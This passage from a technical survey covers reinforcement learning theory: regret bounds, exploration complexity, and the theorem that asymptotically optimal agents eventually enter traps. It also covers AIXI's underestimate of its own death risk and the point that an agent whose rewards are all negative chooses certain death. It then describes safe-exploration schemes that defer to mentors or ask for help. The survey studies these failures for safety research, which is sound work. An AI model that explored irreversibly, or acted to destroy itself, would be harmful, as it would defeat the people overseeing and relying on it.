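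An agent without such a sampler has to travel to the states it wants to learn about. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) measures how long this takes by the diameter D of an MDP. D is the average number of steps the best policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this number is largest. The visible 20-bit lock has a diameter of about 20, if the captain can lock the chest again. A chart with a reef has an infinite diameter, because no policy gets the ship off the reef. Every finite MDP that is ergodic in Hutter's sense has a finite diameter, so D can be used to compare MDPs that all meet his yes-or-no condition.

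The UCRL2 algorithm keeps a set of MDPs that are statistically plausible given the data. It picks the MDP in this set with the highest achievable average reward and follows a nearly optimal policy for it. Once it has taken some action in some state as many times under this policy as it had before adopting it, it updates the set and chooses again. If the chosen MDP is close to the true one, the agent earns nearly the best possible reward, and otherwise the data it collects shrink the set.

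With probability at least 1 − δ, UCRL2's undiscounted regret after T steps, counted from the first step, satisfies

regret ≤ 34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ)).

Jaksch and colleagues also prove that, for any algorithm, there is an MDP with S states, A actions and diameter D in which its expected regret after T steps is at least 0.015 · √(D · S · A · T). This holds when S and A are at least 10, D is at least 20 times the logarithm of S to base A, and T is at least DSA. Apart from constants and logarithms, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of √(DS).

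For an MDP with 10 states, 10 actions and a diameter of 20, the theorem needs about 3 trillion steps to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an average regret of at most 0.1 per step. The lower bound implies that for any algorithm, there is an MDP of this size in which the expected regret is at least 0.001 per step after 450,000 steps. The upper bound is too high to guarantee much for a real agent, but it grows polynomially. Doubling the number of states roughly quadruples the steps required, whereas adding one bit to the code of a blind lock doubles the search.

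The earlier algorithms E3 and R-Max also needed only a polynomial number of steps, but Jaksch and colleagues calculate that these guarantees correspond to regret of order T^(2/3) at best. Some other algorithms had regret that eventually grows only like log T, but those results assumed that every policy reaches every state and contained an extra term exponential in the number of states. UCRL2 also achieves logarithmic expected regret and needs only a finite diameter, with a constant that depends on how much better the best policy is than the second best.

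A general agent can't use these results by treating its whole history as the state. If episodes consist of 20 choices between two actions, there are more than two million possible action histories, and the number of steps UCRL2 needs grows with the square of the number of states. Without restarts, the agent can never return to an earlier history, so the diameter is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply. Even when an environment has only a few underlying states, hiding them from the agent can exponentially increase the number of steps it needs to learn. Lattimore and colleagues cite a 2005 paper by Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour for exponential bounds on learning finite POMDPs, and describe those bounds as essentially unimprovable.

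### Separating estimation from exploration

The visible lock takes as few steps as a prediction problem, while the blind lock takes about as many as a search through all the codes. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) defines the decision-estimation coefficient, which measures this difference for any class of models.

In each of T rounds, a learner makes a decision π, such as a code to enter or a policy for a whole episode. It then receives a reward and an observation, whose probabilities M(π) depend only on the decision and the true model M. The learner knows a class that contains M. Rounds are independent, so no mistake has consequences beyond its own round. Write f(M, π) for the expected reward of π under M, and π_M for the best decision under M. If the learner's current estimate of the model is M̂, the coefficient for a number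 λ > 0 is

dec(λ) = min(p) max(M) E[f(M, π_M) − f(M, π) − λ · H²(M(π), M̂(π))],

where the learner draws π from the distribution p, and H² is the squared Hellinger distance between the results that M and M̂ predict.

The first two terms give the regret of the decision. The last term is large when the result would show that the estimate is wrong. If the coefficient is small, the learner can expect either low regret or an informative result in every round, whichever model is true.

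Rearranging the definition shows that the expected regret in a round is at most dec(λ) plus λ times the expected squared distance. Adding up the rounds gives

regret ≤ T · dec(λ) + λ · Est(T),

where dec(λ) is now the largest value for any estimate and Est(T) is the total squared distance between the true model's predictions and the estimates. For a finite class, Est(T) is at most the logarithm of the number of models, according to *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023). The learner therefore has the same kind of error budget as the forecaster. What differs is λ, the regret it may have to accept for each unit of that budget.

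The blind lock with N codes shows how large λ can get. Suppose the estimate is that no code earns anything. If the captain enters the right code, his regret is 0 and the squared distance is 2. If he enters a wrong one, his regret is 1 and the squared distance is 0. His best plan is to draw a code uniformly at random, which makes the coefficient 1 − (1 + 2λ)/N. This falls to zero only when λ reaches about N/2, which is 524,000 for a 20-bit code. Multiplying by the budget of ln N, or 13.9, gives about 7 million failures, which is 14 times the true average but on roughly the right scale.

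A forecaster sees the next bit whatever she guesses. Suppose her estimate gives 0 and 1 a probability of one half each, while the true model gives one of them a probability of 1. The squared distance between them is 0.59 and a random guess has an expected regret of 0.5, so λ only has to be about 0.85.

A slot machine with A arms falls between these extremes, with a coefficient proportional to A/λ. With the best choice of λ, the regret bound for a class of N models is of order √(A · T · log N).

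Foster and colleagues also use the coefficient to prove a lower bound on the regret of every algorithm, so no algorithm can avoid the regret from exploration that the coefficient measures. Their upper and lower bounds don't match completely, because only the upper bound includes the estimation term. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* improves these results but doesn't close the gap.

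Some of the lower bounds are as severe as the lock's, so exploration can be slow even when the optimal value has a simple formula. Suppose the learner knows d features of each state and action, and the optimal value is a linear function of them. The coefficient then gives a lower bound of order 2^d for reinforcement learning, or only of order d if the environment is deterministic. With 20 features, 2^d is about a million.

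The distribution p that achieves the minimum is also the learner's exploration plan. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) contrasts this with statistical learning, where to a first approximation there is only one algorithm. A decision maker must explore in a way that suits the particular class, so one can't separate the difficulty of a problem from how to solve it.

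### Choosing from a list of policies

The decision-estimation theory assumes that the true model belongs to the class. Forecasters don't need this assumption, because expert-advice methods compete with the best of N experts with an excess loss that depends on N only through log N. In agnostic reinforcement learning, the goal is the same kind of guarantee for an agent. Given a list Π of policies, the learner looks for one whose value is within ε of the best on the list, whatever the MDP.

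For a learner that classifies given examples, order log|Π|/ε² labelled examples are enough, because each example tests every rule on the list. With 2^20 rules and ε = 0.1, this is about 1,400, ignoring constants. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, contrast this with a lower bound from 2016 for episodes of H steps. For some lists, a learner needs at least order

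min(A^H, |Π|, S · A)/ε²

samples. For 2^20 policies, two actions, 20 steps and a very large number of states, this is about 100 million.

Three simple methods nearly achieve this bound. The learner can test the policies one by one, which takes about |Π|/ε² episodes. If there are few states, it can learn the MDP itself. It can also take random actions and use the same episodes to evaluate all the policies. Random actions match a given policy for a whole episode with probability A^(−H), so this method needs about A^H · log|Π|/ε² episodes. That number is again logarithmic in the number of policies, but it is exponential in the length of the episode.

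Many lists are easier than the worst case. Jia and colleagues measure the difficulty of a list by its spanning capacity, which is the largest number of state–action pairs that policies from the list can reach at any single step of an episode in any deterministic MDP. If an adversary hides a reward at one of these pairs, the learner may have to visit all of them, one per episode.

For the list of all 20-bit codes, the capacity is 2^20. Now suppose that under each policy a captain sails north everywhere except at one place, where he sails south. If the chart has a billion places, the list can contain a billion such policies. But in a deterministic MDP with 20 steps, a captain who always sails north passes only 20 places, so a policy can leave his route at only 20 points, and the capacity is 21.

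If the learner has a simulator that it can set to any state, the spanning capacity C nearly determines how many samples it needs. On the order of C/ε² · log(1/δ) samples are necessary, and on the order of H · C/ε² · log(|Π|/δ) are enough. But in ordinary online learning, where each episode starts afresh and the learner can't choose the state, a low capacity doesn't guarantee that a small number of samples is enough.

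Jia and colleagues prove this with a collection of 2^(2H) combination locks. The learner meets one of them at random in each episode. In a small fraction of the locks, the right sequence of actions leads to a reward with probability 3/4 instead of 1/2, and in the rest the actions make no difference. The learner can't tell from the states whether it is still on the right path. With a simulator, it could return to the same lock until it had solved it, but online it almost never meets the same lock twice. The number of episodes it needs grows faster than any polynomial in the capacity and the episode length.

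They also find a property of lists, the sunflower property, that avoids this problem. Roughly, every policy on the list behaves like one of a few core policies except after passing through a small set of states. The learner can then reuse episodes from the core policies to evaluate all the others. If the capacity is also small, a polynomial number of episodes is enough.

*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) compares how many samples a learner needs with different kinds of access to the environment. Suppose the learner can ask an expert for the value of any action in any state, including actions it has never taken. If the expert's policy is on the list, the number of samples needed is polynomial in log|Π|, A and H and doesn't depend on the spanning capacity. With answers about untried actions, the number of policies therefore matters only through its logarithm, as it does for the forecaster.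 If the expert's policy is not on the list, the learner may again need a number of samples at least proportional to the spanning capacity.

Li considers a learner that can restart each episode from a distribution of starting states that covers the environment well. Even such restarts are not enough for efficient learning in general if the list of policies might not include an optimal one.

### Computing time

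All these results measure steps, episodes or samples, not the time the agent needs to compute its next action. Lattimore and colleagues point out that MERL's running time can be arbitrarily long, depending on the candidate environments. Even if a computer could look up every probability in constant time, finding the values of optimal policies would take time exponential in the horizon. With two actions, two percepts and a horizon of 44 steps, there are about 3 · 10^26 possible continuations. Planning takes much less computation in an MDP with few visible states, because many histories lead to the same state and the agent needs only one plan for all of them.

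## Acting where mistakes cannot be undone

Neither asymptotic optimality nor MERL's step count accounts for the reward that an agent loses after it falls into a trap. This omission matters more because an agent generally can't meet these standards and still avoid traps, as Cohen and colleagues prove in their 2020 paper. An agent that explores enough to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment will, with probability 1, either destroy itself or reach a point where it no longer can.

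### Why an asymptotically optimal agent tries everything

The theorem covers any event, meaning any set of infinite histories, such as those in which the captain's ship hits a reef. An event is accessible infinitely often if some situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan of k steps would cause the event with a probability above some ε > 0. A computer program must be able to recognize the situation and carry out the plan. If the captain passes a reef every month and could hit it by steering straight ahead, the wreck is accessible infinitely often. If he moves permanently to a lake without reefs, the wreck becomes inaccessible.

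For a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. Cohen and colleagues apply this to the agent's destruction, however the reader defines it, and call the agent incapacitated if its destruction becomes inaccessible. This does not limit a chess program, but a person or an autopilot with no means of self-destruction can do very little. They point out that even a pen is enough for a psychiatric patient to harm himself.

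The theorem assumes that the true environment μ contains no "heaven", where nearly maximal reward goes on forever. More exactly, with probability 1 the agent's value eventually stays below some bound less than 1. Rewards of 1 may still occur infinitely often. For example, if a captain earns 1 on nine days out of ten and 0.5 on the tenth, his value under a geometric discount of 0.9 never rises above about 0.97.

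The proof relies on what Cohen and colleagues call the "Try Everything" lemma. Take any computable plan, such as steering at the reef, and suppose the captain carries it out only nine times, although the reef keeps coming into sight. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like μ until he has carried out the plan ten times, then gives reward 1 forever. A program for ν only has to simulate μ, recognize the reef and count to ten, so ν is among the environments in which the captain must be asymptotically optimal.

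He never makes the tenth attempt, so his experiences in ν are the same as in μ, and his value stays below some constant less than 1. Suppose first that the plan takes a single step. Every time the reef comes into sight, he is one step away from endless reward, so the optimal value in ν is 1. The gap between the optimal value and his own does not shrink to zero, which contradicts strong asymptotic optimality. The same argument works for any finite number of attempts, so he must carry out the plan infinitely often.

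The result extends to longer plans by induction. Suppose the captain carries out the first m − 1 steps of a plan infinitely often but completes all m steps only finitely often. Then he is infinitely often one step short of completing the attempt that ν rewards. The optimal value in ν is 1 each time, which gives the same contradiction.

The theorem follows because each separate attempt wrecks the ship with probability at least ε, so the captain survives j attempts with probability at most (1 − ε)^j. For ε = 0.01, this bound falls below 1% after 459 attempts, and it goes to zero as the number of attempts grows.

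For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker theorem, which requires the recurring situation to make up a positive share of all steps in the long run. A reef that the captain passes only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on doesn't count. They also say that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything, even in environments that contain a heaven. The published proof for Thompson sampling gives only optimality in mean, which neither theorem covers. But an environment ν that agrees with the true environment μ about everything the agent has seen keeps its weight relative to μ, so Thompson sampling keeps drawing ν.

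The theorem does not give a time for the wreck, and the attempts may become extremely rare. The theorem also depends on how broad the class of environments is. An agent that must do well in every computable environment has to allow for the possibility that a tenth collision with a reef brings endless reward, even though nobody expects it to. An agent that can rule out such environments in advance doesn't have to keep making these attempts.

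### Training with resets and acting without them

Cohen and colleagues conclude that the theorem partly justifies ergodicity assumptions, since it shows how poor an agent's prospects are without them, but also makes results that rely on them less relevant to the real world. An algorithm designed for Gaussian noise often does only slightly worse when the noise has some other distribution, whereas one designed for a world without traps can fail completely in a world that has them.

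Researchers already knew that agents with small regret in ergodic MDPs fall into traps in environments that contain them. Kosoy (2019) notes in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that algorithms with small regret in sufficiently general classes eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement than small regret from the start, but it is just as dangerous.

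When engineers train a system in a simulator or reset it after every episode, the guarantees for recoverable environments apply to the training. A system that stops learning once training ends may also avoid the problem of exploring where mistakes can't be undone, because its policy is fixed. But the guarantees from training don't cover what that policy does where the world differs from the simulator.

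Kosoy gives spacecraft and surgery as examples of tasks for which a simulation may not reproduce every detail of the physical world. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet new situations after deployment, and that models often behave unpredictably in such situations. If the agent keeps learning in those situations, it has to explore again, this time without resets.

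Some guarantees for episodes don't involve a real reset between them. Kosoy describes a definition of regret that compares the agent in each episode with the best policy for that episode, given what the agent did in earlier ones. A captain who runs aground in the first episode has no regret in later ones, because no policy could do better from there.

Cohen and colleagues compare safe training with childhood. Parents keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so she might break an arm but not her neck while she learns which unknown things are too dangerous to try. A simulator could protect an agent in the same way, provided that what the agent learns there about danger also holds outside the simulator.

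### Estimating the risk of death from survival

An agent can't easily learn about fatal risks from experience, because it never observes its own death. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, work out what this means for AIXI. Its mixture contains semimeasures, whose probabilities may add up to less than one. They interpret the missing probability as the chance of death, since an agent that receives no further percept can't act again:

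L(ν, h, a) = 1 − Σ(e) ν(e | h, a),

where the sum runs over all percepts e that could follow action a.

A value-maximizing agent treats this kind of death exactly like a state that gives reward 0 forever. Death is therefore the worst possible outcome when rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it becomes the best if the designer subtracts 1 from every reward. An agent that knows its environment and expects only negative rewards will choose certain death whenever it can.

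Suppose the captain's ship sinks with probability 0.01 a day on some route. Let μ be the true environment, which includes this risk, and let μ′ be a safe version in which the probabilities of the percepts are scaled up to add to one. On each day the captain survives, μ assigns his observation 0.99 times the probability that μ′ does, so Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of μ relative to μ′ by 0.99. If these are his only hypotheses and they start with equal weights, the weight of μ is about 1% after he has survived 459 days. He now estimates the risk of sinking the next day at about 0.01%, a hundredth of the true risk.

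His reasoning is sound, because surviving for 459 days is about 100 times as likely on a safe route as on a dangerous one. But only a shipwreck could have shifted his beliefs toward danger, and he couldn't have learned from it. Martin and colleagues prove that the weight of μ relative to μ′ never rises while the agent lives. They also prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death on the path it takes goes to zero, whatever the true risk.

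The second proof uses the prediction bound. The total expected squared error between AIXI's forecasts and those of μ′ is at most K(μ′) · ln 2, so AIXI's forecasts converge to those of the safe environment instead of the true one. If the daily risk stays at 1%, almost no captain lives long enough for the limit to matter, but a captain's beliefs start to shift on the first day.

AIXI may never learn what an untried action would do. In another example, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, and as long as it doesn't, the environment where the jump is fatal and the one where it is harmless predict the same percepts. AIXI may therefore go on believing that the jump would kill it. Martin and colleagues conclude that AIXI learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it would survive every action.

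An agent's estimate of a danger may therefore stay high as long as it avoids that danger, and fall if it takes the risk and survives. A designer can't take a falling estimate as evidence that the agent is safe. If the agent asks for help only when its estimate is high, it may stop asking on a route that is still just as dangerous.

### Exploring only through a mentor

If an agent must try everything to be fully optimal, a safer agent needs a more modest goal. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which aims to do at least as well as a mentor, such as a pilot, a surgeon or an existing system that the designer trusts. The mentor doesn't have to be close to optimal, but it must not cause the kind of disaster that the designer wants to avoid.

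Mentee normally takes the action with the highest value in its mixture ξ. When it explores, it lets the mentor choose the action. Like Inq, it explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn, but Mentee calculates what it would learn about both the environment and the mentor's policy from watching the mentor. It therefore has a prior over policies as well as one over environments. Both priors must have finite entropy and give the truth a positive weight.

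Cohen and colleagues prove that, when the effective horizon is bounded, the probability that Mentee defers to the mentor goes to zero, and Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the value the mentor would have from the same position, up to an error that vanishes. Both results hold with probability 1.

Mentee defers to its mentor less and less over time because a prior with finite entropy leaves only a finite amount to learn. It stops deferring only when it has little left to learn from him, so it gets the data that AIXI lacked about a policy other than its own. Its estimate of the value of the mentor's policy πᵐ therefore converges to the true value, and on-policy convergence ensures that its estimate for its own policy does too. Since its own policy always has at least as high a value in ξ as πᵐ, in the limit it does at least as well as the mentor in μ. It can also outperform him,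 because it follows his policy only when it knows of nothing better.

The guarantee still compares the two from the position that Mentee has reached, so it holds even after a disaster. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe. Its own plans can still destroy it if it generalizes badly. This can happen on the first step, when the formula has Mentee defer with probability at most about 0.64, however much there is to learn. In HeavenHell, Mentee would choose its own first action with probability at least 0.35, and if its prior favoured the wrong action, it would then receive no reward from that point on.

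A mentor could instead watch the agent and veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues consider this better if he can recognize the danger in time. But the agent might begin a complicated sequence of actions that the mentor would never carry out himself, simply because it is unfamiliar, and he might not recognize it as dangerous.

### Delegating actions that may be unsafe

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning gives a guarantee that applies from the first step. At every step, the agent either acts or delegates to an advisor, whose action it then observes. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each combining an MDP with a policy for the advisor. In every state, the advisor must never take an action that reduces the best achievable long-run reward, and must take a long-run optimal action with a probability above some fixed ε.

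The algorithm is a form of Thompson sampling with a safety check. Before each action, the agent checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis that is still plausible. If so, the action is safe whichever hypothesis is true, and the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the advisor.

In HeavenHell, the agent needs to delegate only once to a suitable advisor. It delegates its first action because the safe action differs between the two hypotheses, and it learns from the advisor's choice which environment it is in.

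Kosoy measures regret against the optimal policy in the true environment, as a fraction of the largest possible discounted reward. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the bound on regret is of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4) with high probability. Ignoring constants, making the horizon 10,000 times longer divides the regret bound by 10 and multiplies the number of delegations by 10.

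The agent can learn to act far better than its advisor. In a slot-machine problem, every arm is safe, so an advisor who pulls arms at random meets both conditions if ε is small enough. An agent that always delegated to this advisor would have large regret, but Kosoy's agent learns which arm is best.

The theorem covers only finite MDPs and a finite number N of hypotheses, and its regret bound grows faster than N^(3/2). With 100 times as many hypotheses, the bound is more than 1,000 times as large. The theorem also assumes that the advisor never makes a fatal mistake, which is a demanding requirement for a human surgeon.

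### Predicting the mentor's actions

An agent that watches a mentor is partly back in the forecaster's position. Suppose the mentor acts at every step and the agent only predicts his actions. If it predicts with a Bayesian mixture of candidate policies, the factors for the percepts cancel, because all the candidates act in the same environment. Dominance then gives the familiar bound:

total expected squared error ≤ ln(1/w(πᵐ)).

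Michael Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda treat imitation as sequence prediction. Each of the mentor's actions tests every candidate policy, whatever the agent predicted, so the proof needs no ergodicity assumption and holds even in environments full of traps. If the mentor follows one of N deterministic policies, majority voting predicts his actions with at most log₂ N errors, which is 20 errors for 2^20 policies. Plaut and colleagues use the extension of this result to infinite classes, where log₂ N is replaced by the Littlestone dimension d, the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best learner.

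The bound no longer protects the agent once it acts on its own predictions. Wrong guesses about the mentor are harmless while the mentor steers the ship, but if the agent steers, any one of its 20 errors might run it onto a reef. The bound doesn't limit when those errors happen or how much reward they lose.

Random policies have the same problem. Suppose the mentor never takes a fatal action, and let qₜ be the probability that the agent's forecast assigns to fatal actions at step t. The KL divergence at that step is at least −ln(1 − qₜ), which is at least qₜ, so the expected sum of all the qₜ is at most ln(1/w(πᵐ)). For a prior weight w(πᵐ) of 2^(−20), this bound is 13.9, so an agent that drew an action from its forecast at every step could draw almost 14 fatal actions on average. To keep the bound below 0.01, the mentor's policy would need a prior weight of about 0.99.

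An agent could avoid all errors by asking whenever the remaining candidates disagree. But each answer may then rule out only one candidate, so with 2^20 candidates the agent may have to ask 1,048,575 times. The forecaster's bound is logarithmic because she is free to make mistakes.

Plaut and colleagues show that if the agent asks less often, at an average of k randomly chosen steps out of T, the bound on its errors grows by a factor of about T/k. With d = 20, a million steps and 10,000 questions, the bound is 2,000 errors. Imitation also limits what the agent can achieve, because a perfect imitator repeats the mentor's mistakes and never outperforms him.

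### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

An agent that can't avoid every error may still be able to make each one nearly harmless. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) assume that what is safe in one situation is nearly safe in similar ones. They describe each situation by n numbers. If the agent copies what the mentor would do in a situation at distance r from the current one, its chance of catastrophe at that step differs from the mentor's by at most L · r, for some constant L. They call this local generalization.

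This assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which the agent asks its mentor a question goes to zero, then in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never causes one.

The proof cuts the interval from 0 to 1 into many short sections and gives each its own correct action. With a million steps, 10,000 sections and L = 1, a wrong action raises the risk by 1/40,000 on average. If the agent asks 1,000 questions, it has no answer for at least 9,000 sections and has to guess there. It makes about 450,000 wrong choices, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

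The agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, such as one with finite Littlestone dimension d. The agent asks the mentor questions at random times and learns to predict the mentor from the answers, which limits the number of errors. It also asks whenever its current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the agent is about to take, which limits the harm from each error.

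In the 2025 version, the agent asks about k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) random questions and treats a situation as unfamiliar beyond a distance of T^(−1/(n+1)). Leaving out constants and logarithms, the total added risk of catastrophe is

(number of errors) · (added risk per error) = d · T^(1/(2n+2)) · L · T^(−1/(n+1)) = d · L · T^(−1/(2n+2)).

This goes to zero as T grows. For n = 1 and a million steps, the agent asks roughly 32,000 random questions. It makes about 32 · d errors, each adding at most 0.001 · L to the risk.

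The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions and no resets. Plaut and colleagues proved in 2025 that it can, under similar assumptions. Their proof uses the change in the next state's probabilities where the 2024 paper used the risk of catastrophe. Roughly, if the agent's errors have only a small probability of leading it away from the states the mentor would have reached, and one such departure loses at most T units of reward, then the agent's regret is at most about T times that probability.

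Their bound on regret is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), and so is the number of questions. Regret here compares the agent with the mentor when both begin in the same state and then act separately. An agent that enters hell while its mentor enters heaven therefore has a regret of T − 1, a loss that would not violate Mentee's guarantee.

The state space can be infinite, which Kosoy's theorem doesn't allow, but the number of questions depends heavily on n. If we ignore constants and logarithms, an agent that runs for a million steps asks a question at about 3% of them when n = 1 and at about 53% when n = 10. With n = 10, the share falls to 1% only after about 10^44 steps. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and suggest that starting with recorded demonstrations could reduce them considerably.

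The agent must also observe the full state and measure the distance between situations perfectly. The paper compares this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build. If the agent mistakes a new kind of reef for open water, it won't ask for help.

### Making only moves that one can probably undo

A mentor isn't always available. Pieter Abbeel and Teodor Moldovan proposed in 2012 that an agent should avoid situations from which it probably couldn't return. In its simplest form, the rule allows an action only if the agent believes it could probably get back to its present state. Plaut and colleagues group this work with Bayesian approaches that don't involve asking for help and have no regret bounds.

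How safe the rule is depends on the agent's beliefs. If the captain gives too little weight to reefs, he sails onto one while expecting to return. Requiring a high probability of return for each trip doesn't protect him for life either. If every trip has an independent 99% chance of return, he has only about a 37% chance of completing 100 trips. Surviving also lowers his estimate of the danger, so he may start taking trips he should refuse.

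The rule also excludes harmless moves, such as a ship leaving a shipyard it can never return to. Value-stability allows such moves, but an agent must know much more about its environment to judge whether it can regain its rewards.

The approaches compare as follows:

| Approach | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Help needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentee (Cohen and colleagues) | The priors include the true environment and the mentor's policy; bounded horizon | Eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position | Probability of asking goes to zero, at no stated rate |
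| Delegation (Kosoy) | Finite MDPs and hypotheses; the advisor avoids traps and sometimes acts optimally | Small regret from the start against the optimal policy | Order (1 − γ)^(−1/4) delegations |
| Predicting a mentor who always acts | The prior includes the mentor's policy | Total squared error of at most ln(1/w) | Every step |
| Avoiding catastrophe (Plaut and colleagues, 2024) | Learnable class of mentor policies; local generalization | Added risk of catastrophe goes to zero | Order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) questions, up to logarithms |
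| Earning reward in an MDP (Plaut and colleagues, 2025) | The same, with fully observed states | Average regret against the mentor goes to zero, counted from the start | Order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) questions |
| Staying where return is likely | Accurate beliefs about which moves one can undo | No regret bound | None |

### Mentee on a small grid

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in a simulation on a 10×10 grid with walls, traps and reward dispensers. A dispenser gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 at each step, and the nearest one is at least five moves from the start. Each cell contains a trap with probability 0.2. An agent that enters a trap receives a reward of −30 at every step forever, so each step there cancels the average reward from 40 steps at a dispenser. The mentor knows where the traps are and avoids them, but otherwise moves at random.

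Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and its own mentor. It deferred to the mentor in 6.7% of steps. The other learning agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee did better than the mentor because it could return to a dispenser once it had found one, while the mentor kept wandering.

The test shows that, when its assumptions hold, an approximate version of Mentee can learn from a mentor who is safe but otherwise performs poorly, and then outperform him. Cohen and colleagues made sure the assumptions held in the test. The mentor never makes a mistake about a trap, and his policy is one of the 15^100 that Mentee considers. The agents also know in advance what a cell can contain.

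The test provides much less evidence about how reliable Mentee is. Even if Mentee had avoided every trap in all 20 runs, a true failure rate of up to 14% would still be compatible with the result at 95% confidence. The agents planned only six steps ahead and used random sampling to estimate the values of their plans, so the test can't confirm theorems about ideal agents in the limit. It also doesn't show what happens when the mentor occasionally steps into a trap, or when the mentor's behaviour matches none of Mentee's hypotheses.
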